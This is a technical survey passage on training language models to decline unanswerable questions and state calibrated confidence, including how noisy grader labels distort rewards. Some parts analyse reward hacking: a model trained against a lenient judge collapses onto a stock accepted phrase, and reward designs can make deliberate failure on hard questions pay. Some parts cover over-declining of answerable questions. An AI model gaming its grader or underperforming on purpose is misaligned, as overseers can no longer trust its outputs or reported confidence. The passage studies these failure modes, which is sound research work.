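A benchmark can also be built so that surface signs don't reveal which questions are unanswerable. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the game Minecraft. The unanswerable ones concern features that the game's wiki documented only after 31 March 2025, and the models could search only older pages. The same program generated both kinds of question, and the researchers removed any that contained words such as "new" or "recently".

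The researchers tested 27 models, some both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations. In 38 configurations, one round of document search made the model significantly more likely to admit that it lacked the answer. Allowing up to two more searches reversed part of that gain in 30 configurations, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Larger models answered more accurately but were no better at admitting ignorance. When the researchers switched to a prompt from another benchmark, RefusalBench, that tells models to rely only on the supplied documents, the models declined many of the answerable questions.

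Declining too little is at least as common a failure as declining too much. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that leading models struggle to decline unanswerable questions on most of its datasets, and that larger models do almost no better. Training after pretraining helped overall, but the stage that rewards only correct answers made models worse at declining.

### Training a model to decline

Wu, Liu and colleagues tried to remedy this by using the score with t as a training reward for Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems. They drew a new t at random for each training example and stated it in the prompt. On AIME 2024, the model declined about as often whatever t was. It declined too often even at t = 0, where declining can never score higher than answering, so it scored lower there than a model trained on correctness alone.

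In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) give a correct answer 1 − t, a wrong one −t and declining 0, which is the same score multiplied by 1 − t. They point out that if all eight responses to a question are attempts, t lowers every reward by the same amount, so subtracting the group average cancels it. The model therefore learns about the stakes only from groups that contain both attempts and refusals.

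In one experiment, Qwen3-14B was trained on 504 TriviaQA questions in four ways, with three seeds each, and tested on 2,000 others. Before training, the model answered 79.4% of the test questions and got 42.9% of its answers wrong. The trained versions answered between 27.5% and 46.3% of the questions and got 22.1% to 31.0% of their answers wrong. Training made the model more cautious, but raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions answered by only about 2 points. This happened even in a control whose reward ignored the stated threshold. The differences between the four versions changed direction from seed to seed.

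A separate component worked better in the same experiments. The original Qwen3-14B wrote all the answers, and one of two filters decided which to show. The first asked the original model whether each answer was true. The second, a learned selector, was a copy of the model with a small trained adapter, fitted to 8,000 graded answers. Terven and colleagues calibrated both on 500 further questions. These are the results at t = 0.65, with the selector averaged over three seeds:

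| | Original model's judgement | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered | 40.2% | about 41% |
| Wrong among answered | 23.0% | 16.2% |
| Right answers per 100 questions | 31 | 34 |
| Score per question | 0.048 | 0.077 |

This is a real counterpart to E and F. The two filters decline almost equally often, but the selector is better at choosing when to decline. Its AUROC over all usable answers was 0.852, compared with 0.779 for the original model's judgement.

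At t = 0.85, filtering by the original model's judgement let through only two of the 2,000 answers. Calibration had corrected the overall level of its confidence, but the model rated almost no answers above 85%. At the same threshold, the selector answered 20.9% of the questions, and 11.3% of its answers were wrong. A filter with little resolution can therefore reject nearly every answer when the stakes rise, even though many of those answers are correct.

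The selector's advantage did not fully carry over to NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. At t = 0.65 it answered 14.7% of them and got 45.7% of its answers wrong. The score is positive only when fewer than 35% of answers are wrong, so declining every question would have scored higher. The selector's AUROC was still 0.787, so it ranked the answers well but set the cut-off in the wrong place. Terven and colleagues also found that exact-match grading had marked some right answers wrong. Correcting the cases they reviewed brought the selector's score on NQ-Open close to zero, but not clearly above it.

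Another route is to train the stated confidence and let the user's t decide afterwards. Wu, Liu and colleagues show that this leads back to the RLCR reward. Suppose the system shows an answer only when its confidence c is at least t, and scores it 2(1 − t) if right and −2t if wrong. Averaging over all t from 0 to 1 gives

right answer: ∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 2c − c²

wrong answer: ∫₀ᶜ −2t dt = −c²

These are the two RLCR rewards, so RLCR already gives a model credit for declining well, averaged over every level of stakes. Tan and colleagues prove that any other positive weighting of the thresholds also makes it optimal for a model to report its confidence honestly and try its best, provided the average stays finite.

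One way to test the result is to have the model decline whenever its confidence is below 0.5 and measure how often it makes the right choice, either showing a right answer or withholding a wrong one. The last column gives the rate for the better of two fixed policies, always answering and always declining.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Right choice | Best fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.1% | 33.8% | 70.9% |
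| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B, trained | 39.5% | 78.2% | 60.5% |
| BeyondAIME | GPT-5 | 68.0% | 71.8% | 68.0% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6.2% | 14.2% | 93.8% |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B, trained | 5.8% | 54.0% | 94.2% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 43.8% | 72.9% | 56.2% |

On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the trained model's choices about when to answer are far better than any fixed policy, but on SimpleQA they are much worse than declining everything. The AUROC on SimpleQA rose from 0.561 to 0.704, which partly supports Wu, Liu and colleagues' description of calibration as a skill that transfers from mathematics to factual questions. However, a user who relied on the model's cut-off of 0.5 would still see far too many wrong answers.

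It is still unclear whether a model can learn to follow a stated threshold directly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) criticises rewards with a fixed penalty because they build in one level of risk, and proposes RLEC, a method for adapting to a confidence target in the prompt without an outside rule.

### Hedging in words

Hedging fails in the same way as declining when a model does it on every question, although it seems less wasteful because a hedged answer still gives the user something to use. If model A, which is right 60% of the time, writes "probably" before all 100 answers, the word has no more resolution than a constant confidence of 0.6. If model B hedges only on the 50 answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.3, its hedges carry the same information as its confidence numbers. Comparing the success rates of hedged and unhedged answers,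 within one dataset if possible, shows whether the hedges are informative.

The three-outcome score doesn't discourage blanket hedging, because a right answer earns 1 with or without a "probably". Kalai and colleagues say they kept the three outcomes simple on purpose, and suggest that evaluations should also handle phrases such as "I would guess".

Readers also interpret the same phrase differently. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore represent a hedge as a spread of probabilities, with an average and a degree of agreement between readers. Their method has four steps:

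1. Several language models read a response and estimate how likely it sounds to be correct.
2. A formula fitted to graded answers shifts the average towards the actual success rate.
3. The program looks up hedging phrases whose spread is closest to the corrected one.
4. A language model rewrites the response with those phrases.

In tests of five open models on three question sets, the rewritten responses were up to 58% better calibrated on the kind of questions used for fitting. Yeh and colleagues also measure how surprised a reader should be to learn whether the answer was right. Wrong answers score worst on this measure when they are confident and readers interpret them alike. The measure improved by up to 66%.

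The second step is a recalibration, so it can't recover a distinction that the original wording lacked. If a model hedges equally on everything, this step can at best find a phrase that matches the base rate. The method can also start from other signals, such as agreement among sampled answers, which may contain the missing information. The readers in these experiments were language models, so we can't conclude from the results whether people make better decisions with the rewritten hedges.

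### When caution pays

Declining more often is worthwhile when errors are harmful enough. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a false claim about how much weight an elevator can carry.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini declined 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-mini scores higher for any t above about 0.04, because its accuracy is only 2 points lower and its error rate is 49 points lower. But only 46% of the answers it gave were right, so for t above 0.46 it would score higher by declining every question. These figures don't show how many of the declined questions GPT-5-mini would have got right.

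Kalai and colleagues' own experiment lets us estimate that share for four larger models. They asked each model all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, then applied a check in which the model answered twice, judged whether the two answers were consistent, and declined if they weren't. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty. The last column shows what share of the answers removed by the check were right.

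| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Share of removed answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71%, 61% | 28%, 9% | about 34% |
| GPT-5 | 49%, 42% | 44%, 14% | about 19% |
| Grok 4 | 49%, 36% | 47%, 15% | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37%, 34% | 30%, 20% | about 23% |

The check removes mostly wrong answers, so whether the model declines depends at least partly on its chance of success. Declining helps whenever t is above the share in the last column, but a user with low stakes who would welcome a guess that is right one time in three is worse off.

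Declining is better than answering when the penalty for errors is high enough. With the check, 87% of Gemini's answers are right, so they are worth having for t up to about 0.87. At t = 0.9, where an error loses 9 points, the user would do better with no answers. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when an error lost 3 or 9 points, which is worse than declining every question, even though the prompt stated the scoring.

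## How do wrong correctness labels lower the confidence a model learns?

A calibration reward compares a model's confidence with a grader's judgment, which is sometimes wrong. If the grader sometimes rejects correct answers, the model gets a higher reward by stating a confidence below its true chance of being right.

Say that the grader rejects a share a of correct answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones. An answer with a true chance p of being correct can get the label 1 by being correct and accepted, with probability (1 − a)p, or by being wrong and accepted anyway, with probability b(1 − p). Its chance of getting the label 1 is therefore

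q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = b + (1 − a − b)p

The earlier Brier calculation works for any event with a fixed chance. Here the event is the grader's approval, so the expected loss is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), and the best confidence to state is q. Stating q is also best under every other proper score.

If a grader rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one (a = 0.1 and b = 0), answers with true chances of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20 of being correct get confidences of 0.855, 0.54 and 0.18, so the most reliable answers lose the most confidence. Even an answer that is certainly right gets only 0.9, because the grader will reject it one time in ten.

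The gap between any two answers shrinks by the factor 1 − a − b:

q₁ − q₂ = (1 − a − b)(p₁ − p₂)

Resolution is a variance, so it shrinks by the square of that factor. Model B from the earlier examples states 0.9 on half its answers and 0.3 on the other half. With this grader it should state 0.81 and 0.27, and its resolution falls from 0.09 to 0.073.

The faulty labels let a model get a larger share of the possible gain in Brier score from a constant confidence. For a model with B's answers that starts out stating 0.95 every time, learning B's distinction brings 42% of the total gain when the labels are correct. With the faulty labels, dropping to the best constant, 0.54, gains 0.168, and learning the distinction adds only 0.073, or 30% of the total.

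But if the error rates a and b are the same for every answer and add up to less than 1, a higher p always gives a higher q, so the order of the answers and the AUROC against the truth stay the same. Uniform errors therefore make the best confidence too low or too compressed, but it is still informative, and a small set of trustworthy labels is enough to rescale it.

### Errors that depend on the question

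Real graders make more errors in some subjects than in others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers accept on average 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of a model's correct mathematics answers, 50% of its correct science answers, and no wrong answers. Training should then move the model's confidence toward 0.54 for a mathematics answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct, and toward 0.40 for a science answer with a 0.8 chance. Because the model can easily recognise the subject, it would learn to report higher confidence in the mathematics answer, even though that answer is less likely to be correct.

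Label errors can also depend on problem difficulty. One verifier in the survey, which judged answers without a reference solution, rejected 49.0% of the correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If we ignore the wrong answers it accepted, a 0.9 chance of answering an easy problem correctly becomes a 0.895 chance of being labeled correct, while a 0.5 chance on a hard problem becomes 0.255. The gap grows from 0.40 to 0.64. A model trained on these labels would seem very good at telling easy problems from hard ones when measured against them, although its confidence on the hard problems would be much too low.

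Some errors depend on how the model writes its answer. In an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and they had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the reference. A model can learn to avoid these rejections by writing in the format that the checker accepts, so a may fall during training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that language models used as graders are sensitive to the position of an answer and the wording of the prompt, and concludes that their errors are neither uniform nor independent.

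### When wrong labels raise confidence

Wrong labels lower the learned confidence only if p is above b/(a + b). Below that point q is larger than p, so a grader that accepts many wrong answers teaches a model to be overconfident on hard questions. The table applies the formula to three measured pairs of error rates. The rates for the rule checker and the language-model judge come from the survey and were measured on answers to MATH-500. The exact-match rates come from *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), where exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones.

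| | Rule checker | Exact match | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected, a | 10.4% | 41.7% | 16.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted, b | 0% | 0% | 33.6% |
| Best confidence at p = 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Best confidence at p = 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Best confidence at p = 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Share of resolution that remains | 80% | 34% | 25% |

With the language-model judge, confidence rises on every question the model gets right less than about two thirds of the time. A question it solves one time in ten would get a confidence of 0.39.

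*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a judge that is too generous on hard problems. The judge returns the probability that an answer is correct instead of a yes or a no. On hard problems its mean probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, so a model that learned to match those probabilities would be 11 percentage points overconfident on average. On the full training set the same judge was slightly underconfident, so one grader can make a model overconfident on some problems and underconfident on others.

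The error rates can also change while the model trains. In one study in the survey, the share of wrong answers that a verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model it judged became stronger, so b rose from 0.32 to 0.83. In another, a model was trained against a language-model judge that accepted a stock opening phrase, and 94% of the model's outputs became that phrase. Neither experiment trained stated confidence. Under a calibration reward, though, an answer that the judge always accepts has q = 1, so the model would earn the full reward by writing the phrase and claiming complete certainty.

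### Giving up on questions that are worth answering

If a reward puts more weight on the Brier term than on correctness, a model does better by failing on purpose whenever its chance of success is low enough, and wrong labels change how low that is. Suppose a reward gives the Brier term twice the weight of correctness. An honest attempt with chance q of being marked correct then earns q(2q − 1) on average, while a deliberate failure at confidence 0 earns 0, so failing on purpose is better when q is below 0.5. With accurate labels, attempting a question with a true chance of 0.55 earns an average reward of 0.055. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers, it marks the attempt correct only 49.5% of the time. The average reward drops to −0.005, and the model does better by failing on purpose.

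The same thing happens when a model may decline. If declining pays whenever the chance of a correct label is below t, then in terms of the true chance it pays below

(t − b) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0, a threshold of 0.8 rises to 0.89. A threshold of 0.9 rises to 1, so the model should never answer. With the exact-match rates in the table, a threshold of 0.5 rises to 0.86. The lenient judge lowers a threshold of 0.5 to 0.33, so the model answers questions that it should decline.

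The RLCR reward has no such threshold, but wrongly rejected answers further reduce its small incentive to attempt hard questions. If the grader rejects 49% of correct answers to hard questions, as the verifier above did, an honest attempt at a question with a true 0.1 chance of success receives an average reward of 0.0026 instead of 0.01.

### Evidence from training

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a model on data in which they had replaced some of the labels with wrong ones. The model, Laya, is an encoder with about 395 million parameters. It reads a message and a question with fixed options, and returns a probability for each option without writing any text. A language model wrote the 2,818 training examples and the 1,065 test items. Khan and Misri corrupted only the training labels.

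The last column gives the gap that the formula predicts if b is zero, using the share of labels that each run actually replaced.

| Labels replaced at random | Accuracy | ECE | Confidence minus accuracy | Predicted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 0.070 | +6.6 points | 0 |
| 10% | 86.7% | 0.064 | −4.6 | about −8 |
| 20% | 83.5% | 0.131 | −12.3 | about −16 |
| 40% | 78.1% | 0.244 | −24.3 | about −31 |

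The measured gaps are 3 to 6 points above the predicted ones, as expected from a model that is 6.6 points overconfident with clean labels. With 10% of labels wrong, the model switched from overconfident to underconfident, but accuracy barely changed and ECE improved slightly.

Khan and Misri also replaced 20% of the labels with the option that clean models most often confused with the right one. Accuracy fell further, to 79.4%, but confidence was only 7.2 points below it. This also fits the formula, because the wrong labels now often agree with the model's mistakes, so b is no longer close to zero.

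Each noisy run used one seed, and the clean figures are averages over four. The wrong labels entered both the training loss and the held-back examples that the trainer later uses to rescale the model's probabilities. Khan and Misri note that no run separates these two causes.

It isn't clear whether Laya's training counts as reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes it as adding random noise to the model's scores and rewarding the noisy scores with a strictly proper scoring rule, which is closer to a calibration reward than ordinary classifier training is. But Laya doesn't generate answers or write a confidence number, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models that do.

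Searches of arXiv turned up no experiment that trains a language model's stated confidence with a calibration reward while varying the share of wrong labels. The training results that Gupta and Joshi compile measure accuracy or reward, and some show surprisingly little harm from wrong labels. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the reward flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. The flips should affect confidence far more. If the model can't tell which questions have flipped labels, then a = b = 0.4 and q = 0.4 + 0.2p, so every confidence should lie between 0.4 and 0.6. An answer with a 0.72 chance of being correct would get a confidence of 0.54.

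Label errors affect accuracy less than confidence because group-based training cancels part of the error. False acceptances add the same amount, b, to the average correctness reward of every answer, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. The remaining signal is scaled by 1 − a − b. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems with injected label errors, using five runs per setting. When the factor was 0.3, the model solved 16.0% of problems at the first attempt if most errors were false rejections and 14.6% if most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8% with clean labels.

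A calibration reward doesn't get the same cancellation. Multiplied out, the RLCR reward is 2cz − c². Averaged over the grader's errors it becomes

2c[b + (1 − a − b)z] − c²

The extra term 2cb is larger for answers with higher confidence, so it varies within a group and subtracting the group's mean doesn't cancel it. Good accuracy after training on noisy labels is therefore weak evidence that the model's confidence is reliable.

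### GRPO can push confidence the other way

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict random events, such as the result of a noisy experiment, and rewarded each prediction with the logarithmic score. They found strong overconfidence, where one might expect hedging. The labels were correct but, much as with wrong labels, similar questions sometimes got a 1 and sometimes a 0.

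The simplest test used a toy model that could state any of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, for each of 20 categories of question. Each category had its own fixed chance of a positive outcome. Standard GRPO drove the prediction to 0.99 for categories with a chance above one half and to 0.01 for the others. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.005 or less for three other methods, including GRPO without the division by the group's standard deviation. All four methods had an accuracy of 0.75, but the AUROC was 0.75 for standard GRPO and 0.82 for the rest, because standard GRPO gave the same prediction for a chance of 0.6 as for one of 0.9.

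The division is the cause. A simplified version of the argument uses the Brier score and a group of predictions clustered tightly around c, with a small spread s. In their setting, all the predictions in a group share one outcome:

- If the outcome is 1, the reward −(1 − c)² rises with c at the rate 2(1 − c), so the group's rewards have a standard deviation of about 2(1 − c)s.
- If the outcome is 0, the reward −c² falls at the rate 2c, and the standard deviation is about 2cs.

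Without the division, the average push on c is 2p(1 − c) − 2(1 − p)c = 2(p − c), which is zero at the true chance. Dividing each case by its own standard deviation turns the push into

p/s − (1 − p)/s = (2p − 1)/s

The push no longer depends on the confidence c, so it is upwards whenever p is above one half, however high c already is. Division causes this by shrinking the large penalties for a confident mistake to the same size as the small gains from a confident success.

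The second experiment used Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given trait of a cell. Real experiments supplied the outcomes, and each group had four predictions. Standard GRPO had an ECE of 0.292, while the other methods had ECEs between 0.036 and 0.040. Bereket and Leskovec analysed the Brier reward and found the same bias in its advantages, but they didn't train a model with it.

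This result applies less directly to question answering, because a group of responses can contain both right and wrong answers. It fits best when all the responses give the same answer and so get the same label. The grader's errors also tend to be correlated within a group. One study in the survey found a correlation of 0.53 across eight responses to the same question, although shared difficulty may explain part of it.

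Where labels are shared in this way, a small error rate could have a large effect. When answers have a 0.55 chance of being correct, the division pushes confidence towards 1. If the grader rejects 10% of correct answers, the chance of being labelled correct falls to 0.495, and the division pushes confidence towards 0. Nobody seems to have tested this combination. Damani and colleagues left the division out of RLCR, so their results should not have this bias.

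### Why the same faulty labels hide the shift

Suppose a model trained with a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers learns to state confidences of 0.855, 0.54 and 0.18 on three equal groups of answers. If the same grader marks the test set, it accepts exactly those shares of the answers, and the ECE is zero. But the confidences are on average 0.058 lower than the true chances of being correct. A model that stated the true chances would look overconfident by the same amount under this grader, and by 0.24 under exact match, which rejects 41.7% of correct answers.

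Damani and colleagues graded their factual questions by exact match, so RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA shows that its confidence agrees with exact match. The true accuracy of its answers may well be higher than the measured 62.1%, by an amount that depends on how well the model had learned to write answers in the reference format.

Feng and colleagues measured the harm from choosing a confidence rule with faulty labels. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed Qwen3-8B answered trivia and multi-step questions and stated their confidence. The researchers used exact-match labels to fit maps from stated to corrected confidence and to choose the best rule for each model and dataset, then kept that choice fixed. People then labelled the held-out answers. On the 141 answers that people could mark as correct or incorrect, accuracy was 48% by exact match and 82% by the human labels.

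The chosen rules improved the Brier score by 0.239 over the raw stated confidence when exact match labelled the answers, but worsened it by 0.103 (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166) when people did. Under the chosen rules, a user who accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 would accept 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 and reject only 7.8 more wrong ones. If exact match made its errors uniformly, no answer would deserve a confidence above 0.58 under its labels, so a cut-off of 0.8 was bound to reject many answers.

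A repeat on 255 new questions found a smaller effect. The chosen rule was worse by 0.017 under human labels, and the interval included zero. Both experiments adjusted confidence after the fact, without training a model.

Feng and colleagues also show which errors do the damage. Let rules 1 and 2 give an answer confidences c₁ and c₂, let z be its true label and let z′ be the grader's. A grading error changes the difference between the two squared losses by

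−2(c₁ − c₂)(z′ − z)

In one example, exact match marked a correct answer wrong. The answer's raw confidence was 1.00 and its corrected confidence was 0.72, so the labelling error shifted the comparison between them by 0.56 in favour of the lower number. Labelling errors don't affect the comparison on answers where the two rules agree, and errors that all go in one direction add up instead of cancelling.

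Even a few such errors can change a calibration result. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) took 100 TriviaQA questions and checked by hand every answer that automatic matching had marked wrong. They corrected four labels for DeepSeek Flash and three for Claude Sonnet 5, and removed one disputed question. Accuracy rose from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek Flash and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Claude Sonnet 5. A model with a mean confidence of 0.90 would have gone from looking overconfident to looking slightly underconfident. They say that calibration improved substantially, but give no ECE from before the corrections. They also didn't check the answers that matching had accepted, so they could not have found wrong answers marked correct.

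Hard benchmarks have larger problems. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used expert-level test. They certified 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. On the revised benchmark, eight leading models gained 7 to 10 points of accuracy on average, and 30 to 40 points on items whose question or reference answer had been wrong. Part of that gain may come from clearer questions rather than corrected answers. The researchers also report a strong association between a model's confidence and faults in the item, which suggests that the errors are not uniform.

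Wrong correctness labels also make comparisons between confidence measures unreliable. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin et al., 2025) notes that automatic graders are sometimes only 85% accurate on popular datasets. It also reports that changing the similarity score above which an answer counts as correct could move one confidence measure from the top of the ranking to the bottom.

### Correcting the labels

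If a and b are known, anyone can invert the formula. One place to do it is after training, by turning each stated confidence c into

(c − b) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.1 and b = 0, this correction changes 0.54 back to 0.60. The correction can also be made during training, by replacing the grader's label z′ with (z′ − b)/(1 − a − b), which equals the true label when averaged over the grader's errors. For the language-model judge in the table, an accepted answer then counts as 1.32 and a rejected one as −0.67. *To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) shows for ordinary classifiers that several established corrections for label noise amount to training on labels outside the range 0 to 1, which counteract the loss of confidence that noise causes.

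The RLCR reward z − (c − z)² equals 2cz − c² when labels are 0 or 1, but not when they are corrected. With corrected labels, 2cz − c² gives an honest attempt p² on average, as it should. The original form with a = 0.1 and b = 0 gives an average of p² − 0.11p, which is negative for p below 0.11, so the correction would give the model a new reason to fail hard questions on purpose.

Two papers apply this kind of correction to training for accuracy. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates both error rates on a small labelled set. On programming problems, the correction raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama-3.2-1B from 8.6% to 8.7%. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a fast rule-based checker and uses a language model to re-examine the answers the checker rejects, which gives an estimate of a. Neither paper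 measured stated confidence, where the correction should matter more. If the two error rates are the same for all answers, correcting a plain correctness reward changes only the size of the updates, while correcting a calibration reward changes which stated confidence earns the highest expected reward.

Using the second opinion directly as the label is risky. Suppose the rule checker and the language-model judge from the table make independent mistakes, and an answer is labeled correct if either one accepts it. The share of correct answers rejected falls from 10.4% to 1.7%, but the share of wrong answers accepted rises from zero to 33.6%. Confidence on hard questions would then be too high.

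*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that such corrections assume that errors are independent and identically distributed and that their rates are known accurately. Both assumptions are doubtful for the graders described above. Estimating the rates also takes many human checks. If people check 100 correct answers and the grader rejects about 10% of them, the standard error of a is 0.03, and a separate estimate for each subject or level of difficulty needs its own sample. Dividing by 1 − a − b also increases the variance of the labels, by about fourfold with the lenient judge.

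A better grader avoids most of this. Feng and colleagues built one that accepts answers matching the reference and checks the rest against a short factual note. A language model writes the note from retrieved Wikipedia passages without seeing the answer. They tested the grader on 998 new answers to trivia questions, 400 of which people had labelled. It scores answers from 0 to 1, so a corresponds to how far correct answers fall below 1 on average, and b to the average score of wrong answers.

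| Grader | a | b | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.821 | 0.010 | 0.17 |
| Best language-model judge that sees only the references | 0.198 | 0.027 | 0.78 |
| Judge with a factual note | 0.082 | 0.073 | 0.85 |

Exact match does so badly here because the answers are often full sentences. The judge with the note is the best of the three overall, but it accepts wrong answers more often than the judge without the note. By the formula, its errors would lower a true chance of 0.95 to 0.88 and raise one of 0.20 to 0.24. Feng and colleagues used this judge to evaluate answers, not to train a model.

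## Which reward terms make a model separate right answers from wrong ones?

Even with perfect labels, a model trained with the RLCR reward can earn most of the available improvement by correcting its average confidence. Several groups have therefore changed the reward to encourage variation between questions, between answers to the same question, or in the order of a whole batch of answers.

### Mixing a question's success rate with the label

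A correctness label is a noisy target. If a model solves a question 70% of the time, each answer still gets a 1 or a 0. But a training program that has already sampled a group of answers can also compute the question's success rate m, and compare the stated confidence with

target = λm + (1 − λ)z

The weight λ ranges from 0, where the target is the plain label, to 1, where it is the question's success rate. CalibSFT uses λ = 0.5 for its fine-tuning examples, and CREDO trains towards a similar mix.

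Let p be the chance that one particular answer is right, given everything the model can detect about it. Under squared error, the best confidence is the average target:

c = λm + (1 − λ)p

For two answers to the same question, m cancels:

c₁ − c₂ = (1 − λ)(p₁ − p₂)

At λ = 0.5, the model earns the most reward by stating only half of the real difference between its answers' chances of being correct. If it solves a question half the time and can spot every failure, its best confidences are 0.75 for right answers and 0.25 for wrong ones, instead of 1 and 0.

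The Brier score worsens by (c − p)² = λ²(p − m)². In the earlier example with ten attempts at each of ten questions, knowing which attempts failed lowered the Brier score from 0.10 to 0. With λ = 0.5, the best score a model can reach is 0.025, which is three quarters of that improvement.

In exchange, the target is less noisy. With 50 samples per question and λ = 0.5, its variance is about 27% of the label's. But this only helps the model learn how hard each question is. It doesn't make it easier to learn which attempt failed, because the part of the target that differs between answers to the same question is still the raw label, halved.

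Wang and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper score, the best confidence for a question is still the true success rate after mixing. That result applies to a model that states one confidence per question. If a model can tell which of its attempts are more likely to be right, mixing can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose a model solves one question 90% of the time (m = 0.9), but its current attempt has a 60% chance of being right (p = 0.6). It solves another question 30% of the time (m = 0.3), but its current attempt at that one has a 70% chance of being right (p = 0.7). At λ = 0.5 the best confidences are 0.75 and 0.50, so the answer less likely to be right gets the higher confidence.

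### DCPO and absolute error

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) first examined how correctness-only training affects Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2024, GRPO made the model's confidence higher and more uniform. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

The DCPO method rewards the reasoning and the confidence number separately. This addresses a flaw in RLCR, where all the words in an answer share one advantage. The table reuses the four answers from the first section. Its last column applies only the Brier term, and only to the words that state the confidence.

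| Confidence | Label | RLCR advantage | Advantage for the confidence alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | +0.76 | +0.26 |
| 0.6 | 1 | +0.61 | +0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −1.04 | −0.54 |

When the answer and the confidence are rewarded separately, a sensible confidence of 0.3 on a wrong answer becomes more likely instead of less likely. But separate rewards aren't enough to make confidence distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Damani and colleagues applied the Brier reward only to the confidence part, the AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

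Ma and colleagues also argue that the two goals conflict in principle. Suppose a model is overconfident and its more confident responses are right more often. Then an update that raises accuracy also raises average confidence, which they prove works against calibration. But the proof in their main text treats accuracy as fixed when it differentiates the calibration loss. If accuracy can move too, raising it also closes the gap from below. Write C for average confidence, A for accuracy and φ for the confidence of a single response. For the squared gap (C − A)², the alignment between the two updates, measured as in their proof, is

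2(C − A)(Var(z) − Cov(z, φ))

Because φ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance, so this is never negative for an overconfident model. The conflict therefore arises only when training treats measured accuracy as a fixed target.

DCPO supervises confidence with both the individual label and the group's accuracy, and the theory behind it uses the absolute error |c − r|, where c is the confidence and r is the value it is compared with. The slope of this error is always +1 or −1. If r is the individual label, the slope changes sign at random from answer to answer, with variance 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an answer is right. At p = 0.7, the variance is 0.84. If r is the group's accuracy, every answer in the group is compared with the same value, which removes this source of noise but also removes any information about which answers were right.

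Absolute error has a worse problem, because the confidence that minimizes it is the median of the targets instead of the mean. Suppose λ = 0.5, the success rate is 0.7 and the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Right answers have a target of 0.85 and wrong ones 0.35. Since 70% of the targets are 0.85, the median is 0.85. Stating 0.85 gives an average error of 0.15, against 0.21 for stating the true success rate of 0.7.

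| Success rate m | Targets, right and wrong | Best under squared error | Best under absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95, 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 0.85, 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.65, 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.55, 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Absolute distance from a mixed target isn't calibrated. It exaggerates confidence above one half and doubt below it, although it keeps the questions in the right order.

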